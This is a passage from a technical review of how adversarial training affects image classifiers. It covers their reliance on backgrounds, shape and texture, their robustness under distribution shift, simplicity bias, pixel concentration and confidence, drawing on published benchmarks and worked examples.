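The comparison between norms is the best evidence against this explanation. In nine of the ten pairs in the table above, the L-infinity network is slightly less accurate than the L2 network. If accuracy alone determined background reliance, the L-infinity networks would have slightly larger gaps, but the effect was weaker in them. This fits the theory that L-infinity training, unlike L2 training, increases reliance on spurious features only when they have a larger scale than the core features. However, the twenty networks differ only in size, norm and budget, so their results are far from independent.

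For Waterbirds, Moayeri and colleagues retrained only the last layer of each network on the usual training images, then compared accuracy on matching and mismatched backgrounds. All ten L2 networks and six of the ten L-infinity networks had a larger accuracy gap between the two than the standard network of the same size. In both background tests, the gaps grew almost steadily with the size of the perturbations allowed in training.

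The Waterbirds result may arise because the extractor represents backgrounds more strongly or because it represents birds less well. In the second case, the new layer would rely on the background because backgrounds usually predict the label in its training images. Retraining the layer on equal numbers of images from each group, as Kirichenko and colleagues did with standard networks, would help distinguish these explanations. If the adversarially trained networks then did as well as the standard ones on mismatched backgrounds, their extractors must already have captured the information about the bird.

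### Noise on the object and on the background

Another way to measure reliance is to add noise to one part of an image and see how much accuracy falls. If noise on the object lowers a network's accuracy by 40 points and noise on the background lowers it by 10 (invented figures), the network depends mainly on the object. Relative foreground sensitivity is the difference between these two drops, normalised to allow for how well each network tolerates noise in general.

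Moayeri and colleagues measured it on RIVAL10, a dataset of ten broad classes in which the outline of every object is marked. To do this, they had to give each network a new last layer. They also used a similar measure, relative core sensitivity, on Salient ImageNet-1M, which covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes and marks the core regions of images approximately. They could test the networks on this dataset without changing them.

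Both measures fell as the L2 budget rose, so the networks became less sensitive to the object relative to its surroundings. L-infinity training lowered the RIVAL10 measure but did not have the same effect on Salient ImageNet. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that spurious features have a smaller scale in Salient ImageNet. With 1,000 classes, they reason, a small change can make a background look typical of a wrong class, whereas RIVAL10's ten classes have very different backgrounds, so a larger change is needed. In their theory, L-infinity training ignores spurious features whose scale is small. The conjecture is plausible, but the new last layer is another difference between the two tests and might also explain the result.

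Noise may also hide an object's fine texture more thoroughly than its outline. A network that has switched from using texture to using the outline may therefore lose less accuracy when noise covers the object, and so appear to depend on the object less than it does. Normalising for general noise tolerance doesn't fully remove this problem.

Consistent with the noise tests, *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that adversarially trained models rely more on spurious features, based on its own analysis of spurious gaps. Moayeri and colleagues repeated their tests on WideResNet-50-2, a ResNet with wider layers, and on five other convolutional architectures trained at an L2 budget of 3, and got broadly similar results. The main exceptions were some WideResNets with L-infinity training, whose background gaps were smaller than the standard network's.

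### ObjectNet and the cost in ordinary accuracy

The tests above measure how much a classifier relies on particular regions of an image. To find out whether this reliance reduces accuracy under a natural shift, Moayeri and colleagues compared results on ObjectNet and ImageNet-C. ObjectNet varies backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, so the usual backgrounds no longer help identify the object. ImageNet-C applies common corruptions, which damage both the object and its surroundings but leave the correlation between them intact.

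Moayeri and colleagues divided accuracy under shift by ordinary accuracy to account for the lower ordinary accuracy of adversarially trained networks. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) measures robustness with a similar ratio. Moayeri and colleagues found that the ratio was about the same for all the networks on ImageNet-C, but lower for the adversarially trained ones on ObjectNet. They concluded that adversarial training reduces robustness to distribution shift only when the shift breaks spurious correlations.

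The ratio is a fair control only if standard networks lose accuracy in proportion under shift. Suppose that they follow a straight line instead:

$$\mathrm{acc}_2 = a\,\mathrm{acc}_1 - b \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{\mathrm{acc}_2}{\mathrm{acc}_1} = a - \frac{b}{\mathrm{acc}_1}$$

When $b$ is positive, the ratio falls whenever ordinary accuracy falls, even without adversarial training. Effective robustness, the distance from the line, would not change.

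Published results show that this can happen. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested three ResNets of different depths, adversarially trained at an L-infinity budget of 4/255. In the table, accuracy under shift is the average over common corruptions and natural shifts, and the last column gives each model's distance in points from a line fitted to a group of models.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under shift | Ratio | Effective robustness |
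|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.0% | 28.4% | 0.44 | −1.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 0.46 | −1.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 70.9% | 34.4% | 0.49 | −1.7 |

By the ratio, the deeper networks are clearly more robust to shift. By effective robustness, the three are equal.

On ObjectNet, a standard network with accuracy as low as an adversarially trained one's would probably also have a lower ratio. Liu and colleagues report a ratio of 0.24 for the standard ResNet-50 and 0.31 for the more accurate standard Swin-B. Adversarial training lowers ResNet-50's ordinary accuracy to 66.1% and its ratio to 0.14. At that accuracy, a straight line through the two standard networks predicts a ratio of 0.12, while a line fitted after the logit transformation, $\ln(a/(1-a))$ for an accuracy $a$, predicts 0.18. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is therefore 1.1 points above expectation under the first fit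 and 3.0 points below it under the second.

Predicting the adversarially trained Swin-B's ObjectNet score requires no extrapolation, because its ordinary accuracy of 76.8% lies between those of the two standard networks. Both lines predict about 19% on ObjectNet, and it scored 15.5%. The adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B also scored 2.6 points lower there than a standard ResNet-101 of nearly the same ordinary accuracy. So the disadvantage on ObjectNet would probably remain with a better control, but the ratio exaggerates it for the least accurate networks. These differences are also small compared with the scatter among standard networks. For example, the standard ViT-B matches ResNet-50 in ordinary accuracy but scores 4.7 points lower on ObjectNet.

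A closer control would be to compare, directly on ObjectNet, networks in the twenty-network collection that have similar ordinary accuracy, such as the standard ResNet-18 (69.8%) and the ResNet-50 adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 1 (70.4%). This would avoid using the ratio, although the networks would differ in size.

Even a clear deficit on ObjectNet would not prove that backgrounds caused it, because the dataset also varies viewpoint, and a chair photographed from above has a different outline. This conflicts with Moayeri and colleagues' claim that ObjectNet affects only spurious features. The contrast with ImageNet-C is also incomplete, because their corruption scores cover noise, blur and digital distortions but leave out weather effects such as fog.

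### More shape, less texture and more background

Adversarially trained networks also have a much stronger shape bias than standard ones. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared standard versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 with versions adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3. On images whose shape and texture conflict, the adversarially trained networks followed the shape in about 67% of their correct answers, compared with about 25% for the standard networks.

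They then altered ImageNet photographs in several ways. To control for ordinary accuracy, they used only photographs that both versions of a network had classified correctly before the change. The scrambled images have their patches shuffled, which destroys the overall shape. The stylised, black-and-white and silhouette images remove or replace texture. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Network and training | Corruptions | Scrambled | Stylised | Black and white | Silhouettes |
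|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 35.1 | 34.6 | 6.3 | 20.1 | 7.7 |
| AlexNet, adversarial | 44.9 | 16.9 | 9.1 | 35.3 | 9.3 |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 58.3 | 49.7 | 13.7 | 43.5 | 10.2 |
| GoogLeNet, adversarial | 38.8 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 44.6 | 24.1 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 56.9 | 58.0 | 10.7 | 17.0 | 4.0 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 48.8 | 34.5 | 15.6 | 53.9 | 22.3 |

Adversarial training helped on silhouettes and hurt on scrambled images for all three networks, as expected if adversarially trained networks rely on shape. The corruption results are inconsistent, and for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 they are worse than the roughly constant ratio that Moayeri and colleagues found. Part of the reason may be the choice of images, since the photographs that an adversarially trained network gets right are probably easy ones, which the standard network classifies by a wider margin than usual.

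*An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) found that shape bias also increased with L-infinity training and in Transformers. The share of cue-conflict images that ResNet-50 labelled by their shape rose from 17.4% to 44.0% with L2 training and 43.1% with L-infinity training. For XCiT-S12, a small Transformer, it rose from about 26% to 47%.

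In their results, the standard ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-50-2 adversarially trained at an L-infinity budget of 4/255 have similar accuracy on ordinary images, at 69.8% and 68.4%. Over the 16 altered test sets other than the cue-conflict images, the adversarially trained network averages 56.0%, against 52.9% for the standard one. It is much better on silhouettes (63.8% against 41.9%), slightly worse on rotated images (65.5% against 68.4%) and far worse under changes of contrast (33.1% against 71.9%). It also has more than six times as many parameters, which probably helps it. None of these sets swaps backgrounds, so a network can have a good average here and still have a larger background gap.

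A network can score higher on both shape bias and background reliance, even though shape is a core feature, because the two tests make different comparisons. Shape bias compares shape only with texture, while background tests compare the whole object with its surroundings. If a network stops using fine texture, both measures can rise even though it uses shape and background exactly as much as before. The following figures are invented.

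| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the bird's outline | 1 | 1 |
| Evidence from its feather texture | 3 | 0.5 |
| Evidence from the background | 1 | 1 |
| Shape as a share of shape and texture | 25% | 67% |
| Background as a share of all evidence | 20% | 40% |

When the background suggests the wrong class, the standard network has four units of evidence for the bird against one for the wrong class. The adversarially trained network has only 1.5 against one, so a slightly blurred outline or unusual pose could make it misclassify the bird.

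An attacker can erase or imitate fine texture with small changes to neighbouring pixels, while changes of the same size are less able to remove an outline or a stretch of water. Adversarial training therefore penalises a network more for relying on texture than for relying on outlines or backgrounds. Chen and colleagues found smoother filters in the adversarially trained AlexNet and GoogLeNet, though not on average in ResNet-50. They also found that more of the networks' hidden units detected simple textures and colours, and fewer detected objects. These simple textures and colours are clearly different from the fine texture cues that cue-conflict images test, and the colours could well help a network recognise grass, water or sky.

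Both changes occur in the same networks. Gavrikov and colleagues evidently tested the same public models as Moayeri and colleagues, because the two papers' ordinary accuracies for standard ResNets and for those trained at the two main budgets match to the second decimal place. A direct test of the explanation would remove texture from the object and the background separately and measure how much accuracy falls in each case.

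### Whether robust accuracy survives a shift

The results so far are for shifted images that had not been attacked. An attacker could also alter a photograph that was already unusual, and a network that resists attacks on ordinary photographs might not resist them on that one. Li and colleagues measured this with 706 models, nearly all of them adversarially trained. They attacked images from the original test sets and from shifted ones, which included 15 common corruptions and four natural shifts for each of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They used the MM5 attack, which is about 32 times faster than AutoAttack and gave robust accuracies that differed from AutoAttack's by an average of 0.16 points.

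Robust accuracy fell on average by 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity attacks, 20 points for those trained against L2 attacks, and 27 points for ImageNet models trained against L-infinity attacks. The budgets were the usual 8/255, 0.5 and 4/255, respectively. The table shows three of the ImageNet models. "Kept" is the share of a model's correct answers that stayed correct under attack.

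| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack | Kept | Accuracy under shift | Under shift and attack | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 78.9% | 59.8% | 76% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 51% |
| ViT-B | 72.8% | 45.9% | 63% | 39.9% | 18.0% | 45% |
| ResNet-50 | 65.0% | 32.0% | 49% | 28.4% | 9.2% | 32% |

Robust accuracy falls on shifted images for two reasons. The model misclassifies more of them even without an attack, and the attack succeeds more often on those it still classifies correctly. For Swin-L, the most robust ImageNet model in the benchmark, the attack turns about a quarter of correct answers into wrong ones on ordinary images and about half on shifted images.

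Models with higher robust accuracy on ordinary images usually had higher robust accuracy on shifted images too. For most shifts, a straight line accounted for more than 90% of the variation. Li and colleagues extended the line to a model that resists every attack on ordinary images and predicted a ceiling of 43% robust accuracy on shifted ImageNet images. On CIFAR-10, the predicted ceiling was 66% for L-infinity models and 71% for L2 models. These predictions assume that the trend continues with current methods, and a new training method could change the slope. The ImageNet prediction also extends the line a long way, from about 60% robust accuracy on ordinary images to 100%.

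They also found that the most robust models lost the most robustness under shift, and inferred that progress on ordinary images brings diminishing returns. This finding depends on measuring the loss in percentage points. Among the CIFAR-10 models they list, the top-ranked model's robust accuracy fell from 70.7% on ordinary images to 44.4% on shifted ones, while the lowest-ranked model's fell from 43.3% to 25.3%. The top model lost more points but kept 63% of its robust accuracy, compared with 58% for the lowest-ranked model.

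Extra training data raised robust accuracy in absolute terms. For one large CIFAR-10 network, adding synthetic images raised it from 57.2% to 66.2% on ordinary images and from 35.9% to 42.8% on shifted ones, almost exactly as the trend line predicted. The best RobustBench entry from 2024 reached 73.71% robust accuracy on ordinary images. If it follows the same trend, its robust accuracy under these shifts would be about 47%, only three points above the best CIFAR-10 result in the original benchmark.

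CARD-Deck and PLAT, two leading methods against common corruptions, gave almost no protection against adversarial attack. Without an attack, their accuracies on shifted CIFAR-10 images were 83.5% and 80.3%, compared with 64.6% for an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18. Under attack at 8/255, their accuracies fell to 0.5% and 0.0%, while the ResNet-18's fell to 30.2%. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found no evident correlation between robust accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy on shifted images without an attack, and they found only a weak one on ImageNet.

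## Overconfidence and commitment to one type of feature

A network that stops using texture or backgrounds has to rely more on its remaining cues. One proposed reason the two kinds of robustness might conflict is that such a network commits strongly to a remaining cue, becomes overconfident, and is then easy to attack through that cue. This explanation makes two claims, that relying heavily on one cue makes a network vulnerable and that high confidence also makes it vulnerable. The evidence supports the first claim for some attacks but not others. The second is mostly wrong, because a network's confidence can change without any change in its decisions.

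### Networks that learn only the simplest feature

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) gives the clearest demonstration of commitment to one feature. To study simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple solutions, the researchers built artificial data with two classes and several features, each of which was enough to predict the label perfectly.

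The simplest feature was linear. Its values were between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separated the classes. The other features were "slabs", in which the classes alternate as the feature's value increases. With three slabs, for example, one class occupies the middle slab and the other occupies the two outer slabs. Shah and colleagues measure simplicity by the fewest linear pieces a classifier needs to make the best use of a feature. A linear feature needs one piece and a five-slab feature needs four.

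Researchers trained a network on a dataset with one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. To find out which features the network used, they shuffled a feature's values among the test examples so that the feature no longer predicted the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 slab features did not change its predictions and barely changed its scores. The network could learn the slab features, because it reached 100% accuracy with them when the researchers removed the linear feature from the data.

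The same happened with images that had a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four convolutional architectures, including ResNet-50, used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues prove the effect for a network with one hidden layer, one linear feature, one three-slab feature and many irrelevant inputs. After a few training steps, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the slab feature by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. This happens because the early gradient steps on the slab feature nearly cancel out. If one class is at 0 on this feature and the other is at −1 and 1, raising a weight helps on one side and hurts on the other. On the linear feature,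 every example pushes the weight in the same direction. Soon the linear feature separates the classes by itself and the loss is close to zero, so using the slab feature would reduce it very little.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when a more complex one is more accurate. When the linear feature could predict only 95% of labels and every seven-slab feature could predict all of them, the networks still used only the linear one, and their test accuracy was about 95%.

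### What simplicity bias predicts about shifts and attacks

If the simplest feature is spurious, a network that uses only that feature fails as soon as it stops correlating with the label. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features tend to be simple, which would explain why they have such a large effect.

Relying on one feature also brings the decision boundary closer to the data. To fool a classifier that averaged all 50 features in the artificial data, an L2 attacker would have to alter many of them. The necessary change would grow with the square root of the number of features, so it would be about seven times the change needed for one feature. The trained networks were vulnerable to much smaller changes. Shah and colleagues computed universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a network when added to many different inputs. The linear feature accounted for 99.6%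 of the L2 perturbation, and in the images of digits and photographs, the digit accounted for 99.3%. The perturbations were nearly the same across architectures because the networks all learned the same feature.

The factor of seven applies only to L2 attacks. An L-infinity attacker can change all the features at once, as the earlier example with two features showed, so spreading the weights adds little robustness if the features have similar scales. But the proof also covers a linear feature whose two classes are much closer together than the slab's. In that case, training still produces a network that relies on the linear feature, although a network that used the slab would withstand larger changes under any norm.

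Simplicity bias therefore predicts that the same network will be vulnerable to both shifts and attacks, but it doesn't predict a trade-off. A method that made the network use several features would help with both shifts and attacks, at least L2 attacks. A method that only replaced one feature with another could make attacks easier or harder, depending on how large a change the new feature can withstand. In these experiments, adversarial training made fully connected networks combine several simple features, which increased the distance to the decision boundary, but the networks still ignored the complex features, so the bias remained.

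These data are far from ordinary photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier demonstrations used partly synthetic data because features are easier to define there. They define simplicity bias rigorously, but for networks with one hidden layer. The extreme form of the bias often does not hold in real photographs. The standard networks that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds learned to recognise the birds as well as the backgrounds, and the problem was how the last layer weighted them.

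A weaker preference for simple features is still a common explanation of failures under shift. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, list background textures, colour casts and watermarks among the simple cues that networks often use instead of more meaningful ones. The bias may also do harm where there is no obvious spurious cue. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that, even in balanced data, it can disadvantage a group that is harder for the network to learn.

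Adversarially trained networks show that a network can rely heavily on one cue without becoming easy to attack, if small changes to the pixels cannot easily alter that cue. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen tested networks adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 3, which had largely switched from texture to shape. Under seven steps of PGD at the same budget, ResNet-50's accuracy was 36.1%, compared with 0.4% after standard training, and GoogLeNet's was 31.2%, compared with 0.1%. Adversarial training is designed to produce this resistance, so the result doesn't show that a stronger shape bias would protect a network trained in another way.

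### Reliance on a few pixels

A network can also rely on a few pixels to determine its prediction, whatever feature they belong to. Duan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inequality Phenomenon in $l_{\infty}$-Adversarial Training, and Its Unrealized Threats*, found that L-infinity adversarial training causes this reliance, which becomes more pronounced as the perturbation budget used in training grows. They easily fooled the resulting networks by adding noise to the few important pixels or covering them.

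Chalasani, Jha and colleagues (2018) had earlier presented similar concentration in logistic regression as an advantage, because adversarial training shrank the weights of features that predicted little, which made the model easier to explain. The linear theory also predicts this concentration, since L-infinity training penalises the sum of the absolute weights and so tends to set many of them to zero.

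Researchers measure the concentration with an attribution map, which gives each pixel a number for its influence on the prediction. The simplest version is the gradient of the label's score with respect to the pixels. They then compute the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality:

$$\mathrm{Gini}(\phi) = \frac{\sum_{i}(2i-n-1)\,\phi_i}{n\sum_{i}\phi_i}$$

where $\phi_1 \le \dots \le \phi_n$ are the sizes of the $n$ pixels' influences in increasing order. If four pixels have equal influence, the coefficient is 0. If one of the four has all the influence, it is 0.75, and with more pixels this maximum approaches 1.

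We can use a linear score to see which changes become more dangerous when influence is concentrated on fewer pixels. Suppose 100 pixels each have the value 1 and their weights add up to 1, so the score is 1. The table compares spreading the weight equally across the pixels with putting all of it on one pixel.

| Change to the image | Fall in score, equal weights | Fall in score, one pixel |
|---|---|---|
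| L-infinity attack with a budget of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| L2 attack with a budget of 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Random noise with standard deviation 0.1 (typical change, up or down) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Setting the most important pixel to zero | 0.01 | 1 |

Concentration does not change how well L-infinity attacks work, but it makes L2 attacks more effective and the score more sensitive to noise and missing pixels. L-infinity training can therefore produce a network that withstands the attack it was trained on but fails on images with ordinary damage.

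*Releasing Inequality Phenomena in $L_{\infty}$-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation* (Chen, Dong and Xie, 2023) measured this in ResNet-18s trained at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and also tried to reduce the concentration during adversarial training. Its method, input gradient distillation (IGD), rewards the network when its input gradients point in the same direction as those of a fixed standard network. The occlusion attack repeatedly covers squares around the most influential pixels with one colour. The noise column shows results for Gaussian noise at the middle strength in ImageNet-C. The last four columns are error rates in per cent.

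| Data and training | Gini | Black squares | Grey squares | White squares | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, standard | 0.544 | 17.6 | 8.3 | 13.7 | 66.3 |
| ImageNet-100, adversarial | 0.933 | 32.3 | 10.9 | 40.8 | 38.2 |
| ImageNet-100, adversarial with IGD | 0.694 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 24.2 | 23.6 |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 0.530 | 56.2 | 36.1 | 52.2 | – |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 0.666 | 40.5 | 18.0 | 40.9 | – |

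The error rates evidently cover only images that each network classified correctly before the change, since several are far below the network's error on unmodified images. The adversarially trained ImageNet-100 network has an accuracy of 70.7% on unmodified images, compared with 87.3% for the standard one, so its error rates cover fewer and probably easier images. Even so, it is about three times as likely as the standard network to fail when the attacker covers important pixels in white.

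On CIFAR-100, adversarial training also raised the Gini coefficient, but it reduced the error for every colour of square. Chen, Dong and Xie suggest that concentration matters less in small images, and that the two CIFAR-100 networks differ little in their Gini coefficients. On ImageNet-100, training with black squares pasted over the images cut the error under black squares from 32.3% to 21.2%, but hardly changed the error under white squares or the Gini coefficient. A network can therefore become more robust to one kind of occlusion while remaining just as concentrated.

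The IGD results are stronger causal evidence, because the method reduces concentration while keeping adversarial training. At the strongest setting, IGD lowered accuracy under attack only from 33.3% to 31.2%, raised ordinary accuracy to 72.2%, and reduced all four error rates in the table. Most of the concentration was therefore unnecessary for resisting the attack. But IGD also makes the network more like a standard one in other ways, which may account for some of the improvement.

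The noise results are harder to explain. When Chen, Dong and Xie added strong noise to randomly chosen pixels on ImageNet-100, the standard network was more robust than the adversarially trained one, but it was less robust under the milder noise in ImageNet-C. They attribute the first result to confidence. The standard network's scores fluctuate more under noise, but its average confidence on images it gets right is 96.7%, compared with 77.1% for the adversarially trained network, so it takes larger fluctuations to change its predictions. They attribute the reversal to the smaller variance of the ImageNet-C noise. But in their linear model, a network with a higher ratio of score to fluctuation would be more robust at every noise strength, so the reversal must involve something the model leaves out, such as differences between images or the networks' nonlinearity.

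### Compressible networks and large learning rates

If a network relies mostly on a few hidden units, engineers can remove the rest and run it on smaller hardware. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) asked whether networks can be compressible in this way without relying more on spurious features.

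They call a list of numbers compressible if a small share of its entries nearly reproduces the whole. For a list $z$ with $d$ entries, the measure is

$$1 - \frac{\min_{y}\|z - y\|_q}{\|z\|_q}$$

where $y$ may have at most a fraction $\kappa$ of its $d$ entries different from zero. For whole networks, they removed between 10% and 90% of the units and measured how much accuracy was left.

Networks trained with larger learning rates, meaning larger steps at each update, were more compressible and more robust to spurious correlations, and they made more use of core features. The tests included Waterbirds, CelebA and a ten-class version of the digit-and-photograph images of Shah and colleagues. So concentration in the hidden layers doesn't imply reliance on a spurious cue, because a few units can represent a core feature, such as the bird, as well as they can represent a spurious one, such as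 the water.

Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to confident mistakes on training images in which the spurious feature is associated with the wrong label. Such mistakes could help because, under the usual training loss, each image influences the network's scores roughly in proportion to one minus the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Suppose a network relies only on the background, which matches the label in 95% of images.

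| Network's confidence in the label that the background suggests | Total pull of matching images | Total pull of conflicting images |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 | 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.03 |
| 99.9% | 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001 | 0.05 × 0.999 ≈ 0.05 |

At 60% confidence, the matching images have the most influence on training and increase the network's reliance on the background, but at 99.9% the few conflicting images outweigh them and reduce that reliance. High confidence during training can therefore make a network rely less on a spurious cue, provided that it doesn't memorise the conflicting images.

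Compressibility alone doesn't determine how far an input is from the decision boundary. It can help or hurt against adversarial attack, depending on how strongly the remaining directions amplify a change. Suppose a layer multiplies changes in each of 100 directions by 1. A compressed version that multiplies changes in four directions by 5 and ignores the rest has the same sum of squared weights (100). An L2 attacker who finds one of those four directions can produce a change five times as large in the layer's output. This makes the network easier to fool only if the difference between the scores for the correct and wrong labels doesn't also grow fivefold.

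### Why confidence does not set the distance to the boundary

The same point applies to confidence, and here it can be proved exactly. A classifier converts its scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The temperature $T$ is a positive constant, normally 1, that divides every score. The network's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Raising $T$ makes the probabilities more equal, so confidence falls, but the highest score is still the highest. Every image, including every attacked image, therefore keeps its label. The decision boundary doesn't move, so the smallest successful perturbation stays the same size.

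The approximate formula for the distance to the boundary gives the same result, because changing the temperature divides its numerator and denominator by the same constant.

The attacker's gradient does change with $T$. With two labels, the gradient of the loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong label divided by $T$. The following example uses a score difference of 4 and an invented value of 2/255 for the smallest change that makes the attack succeed.

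| Scores divided by | Score difference | Confidence | Probability of the wrong label | Smallest successful change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.27 | 2/255 |
| 1 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 2/255 |
| 1/30 | 120 | almost 100% | about 10⁻⁵² | 2/255 |

The number in the bottom row is too small for the single-precision arithmetic that most networks use, so the computer stores it as zero. PGD then has no gradient to follow, so the network appears robust even though an attacker could fool it with a change of 2/255. Extreme scores made PGD fail in this way on the CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein examined.

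With more than two labels, very low confidence can also make attacks less effective. When all the wrong labels have similar probabilities, the gradient of the loss points towards a mixture of them instead of the one that is easiest to reach. Experimenters comparing the robustness of networks with different confidence levels should therefore use an attack whose loss doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. AutoAttack includes such an attack.

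Training usually changes more than the scale of the scores, so confidence and distance to the boundary may still change together. In Chen, Dong and Xie's ImageNet-100 experiments, the adversarially trained network's sum of absolute gradients was 1.9% of the standard network's. Its average confidence was 77.1%, compared with 96.7% for the standard network, which makes it about a third as high in log-odds. Dividing the log-odds ratio by the gradient ratio suggests that the L-infinity distance to the boundary grew about 18 times while confidence fell. This estimate is crude because it uses averages and the gradient of one label's score instead of the gradient of the difference between two labels' scores, but it shows why a less confident network can be much harder to fool.

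### How confident adversarially trained and debiased networks are

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) provides the widest comparison of confidence. It compares 71 adversarially trained models from RobustBench's L-infinity leaderboards with models of the same architectures given standard training. It measures overconfidence as a model's average confidence on the images it gets wrong.

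On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the adversarially trained models were less overconfident than the standard models, both on ordinary images and under attack. Under PGD, the standard models were often more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. The adversarially trained models' confidence was more sensible under PGD and hardly changed under Square Attack.

Grabinski and colleagues also report calibration error, which measures how far confidence is from the share of predictions that are correct. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, it averaged 0.67 for the standard models and 0.19 for the adversarially trained ones. The measure probably emphasises the confidence levels with the largest gaps, and the exact values mean little. The 0.67 is too large to be the usual average gap between confidence and accuracy, which is small for a model that is very confident and nearly always right. Grabinski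 and colleagues also say that adversarially trained models are not always better calibrated on ordinary images, although they are consistently less overconfident.

Two unusual architectures in the comparison produced models with much lower confidence than the others, with or without adversarial training. One rescales the features and last-layer weights to a fixed length, and the other combines three ResNet-50s. The models without adversarial training were still not robust to attack, so low confidence doesn't protect a network, as expected from the temperature argument.

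The proposal also assumes that dropping a cue makes a network more confident, but it should make a well-calibrated network less confident. Suppose that a bird's shape alone justifies 88% confidence in "waterbird", and the background matches the label in 95% of training images. If shape and background are independent given the label, they combine as follows.

| Image of a waterbird | Probability of "waterbird" using both cues | Using only the shape |
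|---|---|---|
| On water | 99.3% | 88% |
| On land | 28% | 88% |

Ignoring the background lowers confidence on the common images and corrects the label on the rare ones. Average confidence on the training images falls from about 98% to 88%. Real networks are seldom this well calibrated, and further training can raise confidence again even with only one cue. However, group DRO on Waterbirds and CelebA worked well only with a strong penalty on large weights, which tends to keep confidence down. Methods that reduce reliance on spurious features therefore do not generally raise confidence, and may well lower it.

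High confidence under shift is a more plausible sign that a network has committed to one feature. Shah and colleagues' networks gave nearly the same scores when shuffling made all the complex features disagree with the simple one. A network that used several features would have become less certain. This overconfidence comes from ignoring evidence, and rescaling the scores would hide it without making the network use any more of that evidence.

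### Training towards high-confidence images

Some versions of adversarial training, such as UIAT, use high-confidence images as targets. They make an inverse adversarial example, which is an image altered within a budget to lower the loss instead of raising it. They then train the network to give an attacked image scores similar to those of the inverse example.

In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Debiased High-Confidence Logit Alignment* (2024; ICCV 2025), Zhang, Weng and colleagues found that training with inverse attacks can increase a network's reliance on backgrounds. They used Grad-CAM to highlight the image regions that contributed most to a network's prediction, then measured how much these regions overlapped with the foreground and background. As they strengthened the inverse attack, the UIAT network's highlighted regions covered more of the background, but they covered no more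 of the foreground than an ordinary adversarially trained network's regions did. An inverse attack can raise confidence through any feature the network associates with the label, including the grass around a sheep.

"Background" here means the regions with low activation in an attention map, not everything outside a hand-drawn outline of the object, so some of it may belong to the object. The finding is therefore weaker evidence of reliance on spurious features than a test that swaps backgrounds would be.

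Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the inverse examples used in training by raising the inverse budget from 4/255 to 12/255. A CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under AutoAttack then rose from 61.5% to 65.3% on training images but fell from 52.1% to 50.9% on test images. They regard the widening gap as evidence of reliance on spurious correlations, but any kind of overfitting would widen it. The starting values are also uncertain, because UIAT's gap is 9.4 points at the 4/255 budget here but 7.9 points in the paper's main comparison.

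Their alternative, debiased high-confidence adversarial training (DHAT), works as follows:

1. It makes an adversarial and an inverse adversarial version of each training image.
2. It uses an attention map to keep only the background of the inverse version, and runs this background through the network.
3. It subtracts the background's scores from those of the whole inverse image, and trains the network to give the adversarial version similar scores to the result.
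4. It adds a loss term that makes the inverse image's scores less similar to the background's.

The table compares DHAT with UIAT on a wide ResNet. The figures are accuracies in per cent, and the L-infinity budget for AutoAttack is in brackets.

| Data | UIAT, ordinary | UIAT, AutoAttack | DHAT, ordinary | DHAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 82.9 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 57.7 | 29.0 | 59.1 | 30.2 |
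| ImageNet (4/255) | 62.6 | 40.2 | 65.9 | 41.7 |

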